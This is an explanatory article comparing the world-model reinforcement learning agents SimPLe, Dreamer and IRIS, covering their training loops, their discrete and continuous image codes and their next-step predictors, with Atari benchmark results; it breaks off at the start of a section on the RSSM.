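# World models that learn behaviour in imagination: SimPLe, Dreamer, IRIS and DreamerV3 compared

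## Learning from a learned model: the background and the shared loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trying things out and receiving rewards. Some agents practise mostly inside a world model, a neural network they train to predict how the environment will respond to an action. They improve their behaviour on sequences of events that the world model generates, which researchers call learning in imagination. A group largely at Google Brain published SimPLe in 2019, applying the method to a broad set of Atari video games. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google, DeepMind and the University of Toronto developed three generations of the Dreamer agent between 2019 and 2023, and a team at the University of Geneva introduced IRIS in 2022. All five agents run the same training loop, but they build its parts differently.

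### Basic terms

At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. In an Atari game the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move or a button press, and the reward comes from the score. An episode is one run from start to finish.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next, and the observation usually shows only part of it. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SimPLe, describes this problem in Atari games. The full state is in the console's memory, which the agent cannot read, and a single image does not determine it. For instance, a still from Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling. To address this, SimPLe reads the last four frames together. The Dreamer agents and IRIS keep a longer memory inside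 their networks.

The policy is the rule by which the agent acts. For each state it assigns a probability to every available action. In these agents the policy is a neural network, which the literature also calls the actor. Training pushes it towards actions that bring the most reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value function gives the discounted sum that the policy will collect, on average, from a state s:

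V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow the policy ]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. A second network, the critic, estimates this value. The choice of γ strongly affects how much distant rewards count. SimPLe trains its policy with γ = 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of an immediate one. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away still counts for about 37%.

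Most of these agents store past observations, actions, rewards and episode endings in a replay buffer. Training repeatedly draws batches from the buffer, so each real step can contribute to many updates.

Model-free methods use experience to adjust the policy or the value function directly, without learning to predict the environment. Two of them are common points of comparison in the literature: PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action. Model-based methods also learn, or already have, a model of how the environment changes. Their main attraction is that they may need less real experience. People learn Atari games in minutes, but the best model-free agents took tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, as Kaiser and colleagues noted, which is several weeks of play in real time.

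This hardly matters for Atari itself, because an emulator can run far faster than a person plays. However, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), who introduced IRIS in *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models*, observe that many real applications cannot run faster than real time, and that each interaction may cost money or be dangerous. They also note that if the world model is wrong about the game, the policy learns to play the wrong game, and generating more imagined experience does not help.

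The term "world model" has taken on a much wider meaning in recent years. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), contrasts the narrow usage in model-based reinforcement learning (a learned transition function plus a reward predictor) with a broader one that includes general-purpose simulators and large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. SimPLe, Dreamer and IRIS use world models in the narrow sense. Their models take an action and predict the next observation or internal state, the reward and, in most cases, whether the episode ends.

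### The loop

Training goes round three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and adds what happens to the buffer.
2. The world model trains on batches from the buffer.
3. The world model and the policy together generate imagined rollouts, which are trajectories that never touch the real environment, and the actor and critic train on them.

The agent then returns to the real environment with a better policy. The loop repeats because early data come from random or clumsy play, which never reaches the situations a skilled player meets. An agent cannot learn to play the second level of a game from a world model trained without data from that level. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 agent could learn in a single pass only because random play was enough to explore its simple environments.

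SimPLe runs the loop in large, separate blocks. It collects some data with a random policy and then makes 15 passes. In each pass, the world model trains first, then the policy trains inside it, and then the new policy plays 6,400 steps of the real game. The world model trains for 45,000 steps on the first pass and 15,000 on each later one. In total, the agent takes 102,400 real steps and about 15.2 million simulated ones, or roughly 150 simulated steps per real step.

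IRIS collects real experience in smaller batches. Its schedule has 600 rounds, and in 500 of them the agent takes 200 real steps, for a total of 100,000. The network that encodes images starts training after 5 rounds, the network that predicts the next step after 25, and the actor and critic after 50. This delay keeps the policy from practising in a simulator that has barely been trained. The Dreamer agents switch between training and real interaction even more often. In *Dream to Control*, the first Dreamer paper, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) alternate a fixed number of training updates with one episode of real interaction, and note that these operations could also run in parallel.

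Imagined rollouts usually start from situations recorded in the buffer rather than from the beginning of the game. They run for a set number of steps, called the horizon, which is between 15 and 50 in these agents. A rollout can therefore start far into a game without the world model having to predict the earlier steps. The critic estimates the reward that would come after the last imagined step.

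Papers on these agents often describe the policy as learning purely in imagination, which is nearly true. SimPLe also trains its policy on the real data, though Kaiser and colleagues judge the effect negligible because there are so few real steps. In DreamerV3, the critic also trains on replayed real trajectories, with a lower weight. In all five agents, the real environment also supplies the data that correct the world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents a more recent agent, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, without collecting any experience of its own.

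### Dyna

The loop is older than deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a family of designs in which one learning process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. Sutton tested a simple version on a navigation task, where the agent simultaneously learned by trial and error, learned the model and planned routes with it. The usual citation for Dyna is Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*.

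Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore explain the procedure in the part of their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning headed *Dyna*. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) with the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After each real step it updates its model, which consists of an estimate T̂(s, a, s′) of the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and an estimate R̂(s, a) of the reward. It then revises the table entry for the state and action it has just experienced:

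Q(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Finally, the agent picks k other state–action pairs at random and revises their values by the same rule, using only the model. These k extra revisions are the imagined practice. They take about k times as much computation per real step as Q-learning, the standard model-free method. But the agent learns more from each real step, and it avoids the much larger computation of solving the whole model again whenever the model changes.

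Two features of the 1991 design have lasted. Sutton planned to use the learned model even though he expected it to be uncertain and often incorrect. A Dyna agent also does no planning between perceiving and acting, because the policy has already learned from simulated experience. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, likewise describes an agent that samples its action directly from the actor network. The first two Dreamer papers credit Sutton with the division into model learning, behaviour learning and interaction, and Kaiser and colleagues took from Dyna the idea of restarting rollouts from real situations.

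The prediction problem has grown since Dyna. A table with one entry per state works for a small maze, but an Atari screen has 210 × 160 coloured pixels, and an agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so the model has to generalise to new screens. It also has to stay accurate over a chain of its own predictions, whereas each of Dyna's extra revisions uses only a one-step prediction.

### Other uses of a learned model

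Practising in imagination is one of several ways to use a model. Micheli and colleagues distinguish it from using the model to search ahead when choosing an action, and from using prediction only to learn better internal representations.

MuZero, from DeepMind, is the best-known agent that searches. Before each move, it converts the observation into an internal state and uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out many sequences of actions in its learned model. The search tries promising branches more often and estimates the value of the states at their ends. The agent uses the results to choose its move and trains its policy network to reproduce the search's recommendations. EfficientZero adapts MuZero to small amounts of data. It adds a training objective that keeps the model's predicted internal states consistent with those computed from real frames, makes a single prediction of the total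 reward over a short stretch, and uses the model to correct old experience collected by a worse policy.

Search lets an agent plan from its exact current position, and it can raise scores a great deal. EfficientZero, which uses search, still held the best result on the small-data Atari benchmark when *Nature* published DreamerV3 in 2025. Micheli and colleagues object that search takes a lot of computation and complicates the code. The objection about code is fair, but the one about computation needs qualifying, because by their own figures IRIS took longer to train than EfficientZero. Search does add computation to every decision the finished agent makes, which an agent trained in imagination avoids.

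Comparing PlaNet with its successor, the first Dreamer, comes close to holding the world model fixed. PlaNet plans online with a learned latent model, while Dreamer took over that model and trained a policy in it instead. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 simulated control tasks and PlaNet averaged 332. This does not show that imagination beats search in general, because Dreamer also had a critic to account for rewards beyond the horizon, which PlaNet lacked, and MuZero's search is much stronger than PlaNet's. An agent can also use its model in both ways. The control agent TD-MPC2 combines a policy network with planning, and Micheli and colleagues suggest adding tree search to an agent like IRIS.

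SPR (2021) uses prediction only to shape representations. It trains its image encoder so that the representation of one moment predicts those of the next few moments, and so that altered copies of the same image produce similar representations. The policy learns from real experience by a model-free method, with no imagined rollouts. Dreamer gets some of the same benefit because its actor and critic take the world model's internal state as input instead of the raw image.

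### Atari 100k and the human-normalised score

Kaiser and colleagues also introduced Atari 100k, the benchmark that later work uses to compare these agents. It consists of 26 Atari games, and an agent may take 100,000 steps in each. A step is one decision, and the emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play at 60 frames a second. The usual Atari benchmark allows 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

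Papers use the word "step" for both frames and agent actions, which causes confusion. Hafner and colleagues state DreamerV3's budget as 400,000 environment steps, meaning frames, and add that this comes to 100,000 after action repeat. SimPLe and IRIS had the same budget.

Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 Atari 100k games by keeping those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than chance within 100,000 steps. This excluded games in which the first reward is very hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well an agent would play them.

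Raw scores differ too much between games to average, since a good result is 15 in Pong and tens of thousands in Crazy Climber. Researchers therefore convert them:

human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the normalised scale, a random policy gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. In Breakout, a random policy scores 1.7, the human reference 30.5 and IRIS 83.7, so the normalised score of IRIS is 82 / 28.8, or about 2.85. In Alien, the scores are 227.8, 7,127.7 and 420, which gives about 0.03. The scale has no upper limit, so an agent's average over 26 games can pass 1 even if it remains far below the human player in many of them.

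The human reference score is also fairly modest. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, lists the human record in Breakout as 864, nearly 30 times the reference score. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, compares scores with the human world record as well as the reference scores.

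### Five designs

In the table, a latent state is the compact internal description of a situation that a model computes from observations. The recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, is the world model in the first three versions of Dreamer. It combines a memory that the network updates deterministically with a part that it samples at random. A token is one symbol from a fixed learned vocabulary, and a Transformer is the type of network behind most language models. REINFORCE is a training rule that makes an action more likely when its outcome was better than the critic predicted. DreamerV3's horizon has two numbers because the text of both versions of the paper gives 16, while the list of settings in the 2023 version gives 15. Both most likely describe the same rollout, which has 16 states joined by 15 steps.

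| Agent | Image code | Dynamics network | What the policy sees | Policy learning method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | None: predicts pixels, with extra random bits for chance events | Convolutional video predictor | Generated frames, four at a time | PPO | 50 |
| DreamerV1 (2019) | Continuous (Gaussian) variables | RSSM | Latent state | Gradients through the learned dynamics | 15 |
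| DreamerV2 (2020) | Categorical variables | RSSM | Latent state | REINFORCE for Atari; gradients through the dynamics for continuous control | 15 |
| IRIS (2022) | 16 tokens per frame from a vocabulary of 512 | Transformer | Reconstructed frames | Actor-critic with REINFORCE | 20 |
| DreamerV3 (2023; *Nature* 2025) | Categorical variables | RSSM | Latent state | REINFORCE for all actions | 16 (or 15) |

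## Turning images into codes: continuous, categorical and token representations

Predicting whole images many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. A 64 × 64 colour frame, the size IRIS uses, has three colour values per pixel at 8 bits each, or 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits. Much of that is background that barely changes between frames. The Dreamer agents and IRIS therefore compress each frame into a short code and predict the code. SimPLe predicts the image itself, but adds a short code for events it could not otherwise predict.

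The usual tool for compression is an autoencoder, a pair of networks. An encoder turns the image into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Because the code is small, the encoder has to keep whatever matters most for reconstructing the image.

Short codes reduce the computation needed for imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues could run 2,500 of DreamerV2's rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor because the model does not have to generate images during them. But a code learned by reconstructing images may omit details that matter for playing the game. Video Pinball was the one game where DreamerV2 clearly fell behind model-free agents, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that its code left out the ball, which covers a single pixel.

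### SimPLe: 128 bits for what the frames do not show

SimPLe's video predictor takes the last four frames and the action, and outputs the next frame at 105 × 80 pixels. Although Atari games are deterministic, four frames do not always determine the next one. Kaiser and colleagues give Kung Fu Master as an example. Each time the player defeats a group of opponents, the screen shows only the player and the background until a new group appears without warning. A predictor that can output only one frame tends to produce a blurred mixture of the possible ones.

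SimPLe therefore gives the predictor 128 extra bits. During training, another network compresses the actual next frame into these bits. The predictor already has the four recent frames, so the bits help mainly with details those frames don't determine, such as which opponents appear. In imagination there is no real next frame, so a recurrent network generates the bits in chunks of eight, using earlier bits to predict later ones. Different bits produce different opponents, and the predictor draws them sharply.

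Kaiser and colleagues first tried continuous numbers instead of bits. The additional network described the next frame by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, while in imagination the model drew its numbers from a fixed standard Gaussian. A penalty in the training loss was meant to keep the two distributions close, but the right weight for it varied from game to game and was usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.00001, so the distributions could differ greatly. In imagination the predictor then received numbers unlike those it was trained on, and it predicted badly.

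This is weak evidence for bits over Gaussians, because SimPLe changed both the kind of code and the way it was generated. A trained network generates the bits, while the Gaussian numbers came from a fixed distribution. The ablation (a test that removes or replaces one part of a system) does not separate these two changes either, since it compares the model with bits to models that have no random code. Across 26 games and seven configurations, the plain deterministic model reached at least the median score in 7 games, a deterministic model with recurrent memory in 13, and the model with bits in 16. In Kung Fu Master, the averages over five runs were about 10,300 for the plain deterministic model and 17,300 for the model with bits, although single runs varied by thousands of points. Modelling chance clearly helped SimPLe, but whether the code had to be discrete remained an open question.

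### DreamerV1: a Gaussian vector

In Dreamer's RSSM, the recurrent state h is a list of continuous numbers that the network updates at every step from the previous h, code and action. The model samples the code z from a distribution. When a real image is available, the encoder computes this distribution from h and the image. In imagination there is no image, so another network predicts it from h alone. Training pulls the two distributions together, which avoids the mismatch that undermined SimPLe's Gaussian version.

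In DreamerV1, z is a vector of continuous numbers. For each of them the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model computes

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is a random draw from a standard Gaussian. This way of writing the draw, known as reparameterisation, makes training possible. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find out how a small change in each weight would alter it. The result is the gradient, and it requires every step in the calculation to respond smoothly to small changes. Here all the randomness is in ε, so z responds smoothly to μ and σ. Gaussian codes already had a record in world models. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent compressed 64 × 64 frames into 32 Gaussian numbers, as Zidan and colleagues note.

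### DreamerV2 and DreamerV3: a set of categorical variables

DreamerV2 keeps the recurrent state and replaces the Gaussian vector with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible classes. The network learns what each class stands for during training. The model represents each variable's value as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the chosen class. Joined together, the 32 lists make a vector of 1,024 entries, of which 32 are 1.

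DreamerV3 uses the same kind of code, and the number of classes grows with model size, from 16 at 12 million parameters to 96 at 400 million. Hafner and colleagues used the 200-million-parameter version, which has 64 classes, for Atari. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the network's output. With 64 classes, this gives every class a probability of at least 0.016%, which keeps the logarithms in the loss finite.

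Categorical variables create a problem for backpropagation. The encoder outputs a score (logit) for each class, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model draws one class at random. A slight change in a score slightly changes the probabilities, but the drawn class either stays the same or jumps to another, so backpropagation cannot compute a useful gradient through the draw.

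DreamerV2 solves this with the straight-through gradient, which takes three lines of code. With shortened names they are:

```
z = one_hot(draw(logits))
p = softmax(logits)
z = z + p - stop_grad(p)
```

The function stop_grad returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. Suppose three classes have probabilities p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the draw picks the second. In the forward pass, the last line gives (0, 1, 0) + p − p = (0, 1, 0), so the rest of the network receives a one-hot vector. In the backward pass, neither the draw nor the stopped copy of p contributes a gradient, so the gradient passes only through the middle term, as if the network had output the probabilities themselves. If a larger first entry would have reduced the loss, training raises the score of the first class, even though the draw did not pick it.

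The gradient is biased because it is computed for a smooth output that the later layers never received. It also has low variance, meaning it changes little from one random draw to the next. SimPLe and IRIS also pass gradients around the step that makes their codes discrete.

### IRIS: sixteen tokens per frame

IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, about one token for every 256 pixels. The method is vector quantisation. The encoder first computes 16 vectors of 512 continuous numbers each. IRIS also has a table of 512 learned vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. For each encoder vector y it finds the nearest table entry:

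token = the i that minimises ‖y − eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is entry i of the table and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. Only the 16 row numbers remain as the code. To redraw the frame, the decoder receives the table vectors in those rows. Unlike Dreamer's encoder, this one involves no chance: the same frame always gives the same tokens. The randomness in IRIS enters later, when the Transformer samples the tokens of the next frame.

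The encoder, decoder and table learn together from one loss. In the notation of Micheli and colleagues, x is the frame, E(x) the encoder's output, 𝓔(z) the chosen table vectors, D(z) the reconstructed frame, and sg the stop-gradient function:

L = ‖x − D(z)‖₁ + ‖sg(E(x)) − 𝓔(z)‖² + ‖sg(𝓔(z)) − E(x)‖² + L_perceptual

- The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels.
- The second holds the encoder's output fixed and moves the chosen table entries towards it, so that the vocabulary follows the images the agent meets.
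- The third holds the table fixed and moves the encoder's output towards the chosen entries. Without it the output could wander, and frames would keep changing their tokens.
- The last compares the two images by features that another image network extracts from them, which penalises differences in shape and texture that a pixel-by-pixel comparison weighs poorly.

All the terms have equal weight. Choosing the nearest entry has the same problem as drawing a class, because a small change in y usually doesn't change the choice. The straight-through method therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output.

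IRIS trains this autoencoder separately from the Transformer that predicts the tokens. Dreamer trains its encoder and predictor with a shared loss, which includes a term that makes the codes easier to predict. IRIS has no such term, so its Transformer has to learn to predict whatever tokens the autoencoder produces.

### How much the codes can hold

A code of n variables with k possible values each can take kⁿ forms, so it holds at most n × log₂ k bits.

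| Agent | Code for one frame | Upper limit | What the model has besides the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 128 binary digits | 128 × 1 = 128 bits | The last four frames |
| IRIS | 16 tokens, 512 possible values | 16 × 9 = 144 bits | Nothing, when it redraws the frame |
| DreamerV2 | 32 variables, 32 classes | 32 × 5 = 160 bits | 600 continuous numbers |
| DreamerV3 (200 million parameters) | 32 variables, 64 classes | 32 × 6 = 192 bits | 8,192 continuous numbers |

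The table omits DreamerV1 because its code is continuous and so has no fixed number of possible values. In practice, the noise ε limits how finely the code can distinguish situations.

IRIS encodes each frame in 144 bits, about 1/683 of the 98,304 bits in the raw frame. DreamerV2's raw Atari frames are smaller, at 32,768 bits each, because it reads them in greyscale. Compression this strong can work because the frames of one game look much alike, whereas it would fail on arbitrary photographs. The decoder can store the fixed scenery in its weights, so the code only has to represent what varies.

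The four limits look similar, but the codes are used differently. IRIS's tokens have to describe everything that varies in the frame, because its decoder redraws each frame from that frame's tokens alone. The policy receives the redrawn frame, so an enemy missing from the tokens is also missing from the policy's input. This is true even in the real game, where IRIS passes every screen through the autoencoder before the policy acts, so that the policy always gets the same kind of picture.

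Dreamer's decoder and policy also receive the recurrent state h. If h already records the layout of a maze, z does not need to repeat it, and the loss discourages z from carrying the extra information. SimPLe's bits need to carry the least, because its predictor also receives four complete frames. So 144 bits may be barely enough for IRIS while 160 are ample for DreamerV2, and ranking the agents by bits does not show which has more information to work with.

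### Sixteen tokens or sixty-four

Micheli and colleagues tested whether 16 tokens per frame were too few by retraining IRIS with 64 on three games. The larger code can hold up to 576 bits per frame.

| Game | Score with 16 tokens | Score with 64 tokens | Change | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 420.0 | 570.0 | +36% | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Asterix | 853.6 | 1,890.4 | +121% | 0.08 → 0.20 |
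| BankHeist | 53.1 | 282.5 | +432% | 0.05 → 0.36 |

The percentages overstate the progress because IRIS started close to the random score in all three games. Still, the additional tokens raised its BankHeist score from almost random to about a third of the human reference score, so the code had clearly been the bottleneck in that game.

Alien is more puzzling. With 16 tokens, the autoencoder often erased the player, swapped the characters' colours and misplaced rewards. With 64, it drew all of them correctly, yet the human-normalised score barely changed. Micheli and colleagues conclude that Alien is also hard for the learning algorithm, and note that other agents score poorly on it too.

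Using more tokens per frame requires more computation. IRIS's Transformer processes 20 time steps at once, each with the frame's tokens plus one for the action. Going from 16 to 64 tokens per frame therefore lengthens the sequence from 20 × 17 = 340 tokens to 20 × 65 = 1,300. The Transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with the others, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length, here by a factor of about 15. Discrete tokens can also lose small details, which is the main argument for DIAMOND, a 2024 agent that generates frames by diffusion instead.

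### Categorical against Gaussian codes in DreamerV2

The best-known evidence for discrete codes comes from DreamerV2. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, once with categorical variables and once with DreamerV1's Gaussian ones. The categorical version scored higher on 42 games and lower on 8. They counted the other 5 as ties because the scores were within 5% of each other.

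The size of the effect depends on how one averages. Replacing categorical codes with Gaussian ones lowered the median human-normalised score from 1.64 to 1.08 and the mean from 11.33 to 3.71. The mean is a poor guide because a few games dominate it. Removing layer normalisation also lowered it, to about 6, but left the median unchanged. Hafner and colleagues prefer to divide each score by the human world record, cap the result at 1 and average over games. By this measure, the categorical version scored 0.25 and the Gaussian version 0.19. Removing KL balancing, which changes how the model's losses are weighted, had a larger effect than switching to Gaussian codes and lowered the score to 0.16.

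A lead of 42 games to 8 is unlikely to be due to luck, even with only two runs per game. However, the comparison changed both the type of variable and the gradient method, because the Gaussian version used reparameterisation and the categorical version used straight-through gradients. It also used a slightly earlier version of the agent. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why categorical variables work better, but they offer four hypotheses.

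Categorical variables can represent outcomes that differ in kind better than Gaussian ones. Suppose an enemy may appear on the left or on the right. A Gaussian prediction that covers both sides also gives a high probability to the middle, where the enemy never appears, whereas a categorical variable can put half its probability on each side. This holds exactly for one variable, but Dreamer draws its variables independently given its recurrent state h. If two variables have to agree on the side, an imagined step can still combine "left" from one with "right" from the other. IRIS avoids this by predicting its tokens one after another, and SimPLe largely does too.

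Sparsity, with only 32 of the 1,024 entries active, may also help the model generalise. The straight-through gradient may make optimisation easier because it leaves out a factor that could make gradients explode or vanish. Categorical variables may also suit Atari because changes in its games are often abrupt, such as when the player enters a new room or a defeated enemy disappears.

Hafner and colleagues also tried replacing the 32-way variables with a larger number of binary ones, but these did worse. If discreteness alone were responsible for the gain, we would expect binary variables to produce it too.

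### Does discreteness itself help?

Later studies have tried to isolate the cause. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal, sometimes through a gap in a wall or a locked door. They trained several autoencoders on a million recorded steps of random walking, then trained a small world model on each kind of code. To measure each model's accuracy, they ran the same policy for 30 steps in the model and in the real grid, over 10,000 episodes, and compared how often the agent was in each state.

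All the codes worked equally well in an empty room. In the harder grids, the discrete codes were more accurate, especially for rare events. Models with continuous codes seldom predicted that the agent would go through the gap in the wall, and they were poor at predicting that it would pick up the key. But the continuous codes caught up when Meyer and colleagues enlarged the world model, and beyond a certain size there was no detectable difference between the methods. These results suggest that discrete codes require less model capacity, which matters most when the world is too complicated for the model.

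To separate the code's content from its form, Meyer and colleagues next took one vector-quantised autoencoder and wrote its output either as one-hot vectors or as the vectors from its table. Both forms are discrete and carry the same information, but the model that used one-hot vectors was far more accurate. They therefore credit the sparse, binary form of the code rather than its discreteness. Like the more accurate one-hot model, IRIS's Transformer does not depend on the autoencoder's table, because it receives each token's number and learns its own vector for it.

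The results for learning a policy were mixed. When the autoencoder and a model-free policy learned at the same time, discrete codes did worst of the three autoencoder codes because their autoencoder learned more slowly. When the autoencoders started training first, the policy needed a third to half as many updates with discrete codes as with ordinary continuous ones. Sparse continuous codes did about as well as discrete ones, which again suggests that sparsity matters. When Meyer and colleagues kept rearranging the grid with the locked door, the agent's average reward per layout was 1,324 with discrete codes, 1,033 with sparse continuous codes and 866 with ordinary ones.

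These findings have two limits. Minigrid is made of discrete cells, so it may favour discrete codes, and the ordinary continuous code came from a plain autoencoder. Meyer and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, which produces Gaussian codes like DreamerV1's, but found no settings that made it competitive and left it out of their reported comparisons.

*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei et al., 2025) applies discrete codes to simulated robots, whose states, such as joint angles, are continuous. The agent plans with its model when choosing actions and does not reconstruct observations. Its code has 512 dimensions, each taking one of 15 values, so it can hold at most about 2,000 bits. The model rounds the encoder's output to a fixed grid, so it has no table to learn, and nearby codes represent similar states.

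In these tests, models with discrete codes learned from less data than models with continuous ones. The best version also predicted a probability for each possible code, trained with cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification), and sampled from its predictions during training. A version with cross-entropy but no sampling lacked the additional gain, so Scannell and colleagues attribute that gain to sampling. Adding randomness did not make up for the disadvantage of continuous codes, since Gaussian predictions sometimes improved results on one set of tasks but made them drastically worse on another.

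They also found that the agent learned nothing when the dynamics model used one-hot vectors, which seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. The difference may be due to the tasks. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, which works for representing whether the agent holds a key, but not for representing angles, where 10 degrees should be closer to 11 than to 90.

A third explanation comes from *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn from recordings of several tasks and then have to handle new ones. In its ablation, on nine environments with six runs each, predicting the next code as a classification problem improved performance, but making the code discrete did not by itself. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the cross-entropy loss.

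The three candidate causes are sparse binary form, sampling during training, and the classification loss. The evidence for each conflicts with some of the evidence for the others. Meyer and colleagues tried a squared-error loss with their discrete model and saw little difference, while Scannell and colleagues found that classification without sampling was not enough. The experiments differ so much in their tasks and models that all three findings could be correct in their own settings, and none of the experiments repeats DreamerV2's comparison on Atari. All three show that merely rounding a code to discrete values explains little, or at least not all, of the benefit. DreamerV2's categorical variables combine all three features, which may be why they worked so well and why it is so hard to separate the features' effects.

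*Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) proposes a world model whose states consist entirely of true-or-false bits. It trains the model on the assumption that one action should flip only a few of them, which fits actions such as picking up a key. The paper covers only the code and the prediction of the next state, so it is not yet known whether such states help an agent learn to act.

### The case for continuous codes

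Continuous codes have advantages where the world itself is continuous. Zidan and colleagues point out that one can move smoothly between two such codes, which is useful for controlling a robot, and that a Gaussian gives a direct measure of the model's uncertainty. Reparameterisation also gives an unbiased gradient, unlike the straight-through method. Even the agent of Scannell and colleagues does not stay strictly discrete when it plans. It averages the possible next codes, weighted by probability, which works because its codes are ordered like points on a scale.

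Zidan and colleagues name blurry reconstructions as the drawback. They attribute the blur to the decoder's Gaussian error measure, which makes the average of several possible images a safe guess. But this is a property of the decoder more than of the code, since DreamerV2 has categorical codes and uses the same kind of measure for its images.

The strongest practical argument for continuous codes seems to be that TD-MPC2, which uses them, clearly beats DreamerV3 on control tasks with continuous actions. But the two agents differ in many other ways, and Scannell and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the code. Their discrete code improved TD-MPC2 further but made no difference to DreamerV3 on the harder tasks. They traced DreamerV3's weakness on those tasks to its training on reconstructed observations. Categorical codes can also work for continuous control, since DreamerV2 learned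 to make a simulated humanoid stand up and walk from images alone.

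## Predicting the next step: frame predictors, recurrent models, Transformers and diffusion

The networks that predict the next step differ in how much of the past they can use, how they represent randomness, and how many calculations they must do in sequence. The number of sequential calculations greatly affects speed because, although a graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel, each step within a rollout needs the previous step's result.

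### SimPLe: drawing the whole frame

SimPLe predicts frames with a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters at every position of an image. Six layers shrink the four input frames, each halving the height and width while computing more features at each position. Six more layers enlarge the result to a full frame. Shortcut connections link each shrinking layer to the enlarging layer of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the narrow middle of the network. The network also turns the action into a learned vector and multiplies the features in the enlarging layers by it, so that "left" and "fire" strengthen different features.

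For each colour channel of each pixel, the network outputs probabilities for 256 levels of brightness. A separate output predicts the reward.

For each frame, the recurrent network generates the 128 random bits eight at a time, in 16 small sequential predictions. A 50-step rollout therefore takes 800 small predictions as well as the 50 large ones that produce the frames. The whole model has about 74 million parameters, and Kaiser and colleagues measured roughly 32 milliseconds per generated frame, against 0.4 milliseconds for a step of the real emulator. SimPLe's simulator is about 80 times slower than the emulator, so it reduces the real experience the agent needs but not the computation.

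### Why a deterministic game looks random

Call the contents of the console's memory m, the action a, and the emulator's rule F, so that the next frame is always F(m, a). SimPLe receives only four frames x, which many different memory contents can produce, so the best it can do is to spread its prediction over them:

P(next frame = y | x, a) = the sum of P(m | x, a) over every m for which F(m, a) = y

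If half the memory states that could produce an empty Kung Fu Master screen lead to one opponent and half lead to two, the right prediction is an even chance of each, even though the emulator is deterministic. Objects that flicker or pass behind others create the same uncertainty.

A model can respond by remembering more, which narrows down m, or by representing the remaining uncertainty with a random code. SimPLe's ablation tried both. As the comparison of codes above noted, the recurrent version and the version with random bits both beat the plain deterministic model overall. Scores for single games, averaged over five runs, show that they helped in different places:

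| Game | Plain deterministic | Deterministic, with recurrent memory | With random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 668 | 1,853 | 1,090 |
| Crazy Climber | 19,380 | 54,700 | 39,828 |
| Freeway | 5.9 | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Krull | 835 | 1,779 | 4,540 |
| Kung Fu Master | 10,341 | 4,087 | 17,257 |

The recurrent version scored best of the three in Asterix, Crazy Climber and Freeway. Memory seems not to have helped in Kung Fu Master, where earlier frames may not show which opponents come next. The runs varied too much to conclude much from any one row, but the pattern suggests that memory and randomness can't replace each other. Among all seven configurations, the version with bits scored best in 8 of the 26 games, the recurrent version in 3 and the plain version in none.

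Random codes also let a model handle games that really are random. Kaiser and colleagues retrained SimPLe with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The results were very similar in most games, without any retuning.

### The RSSM: one update per step

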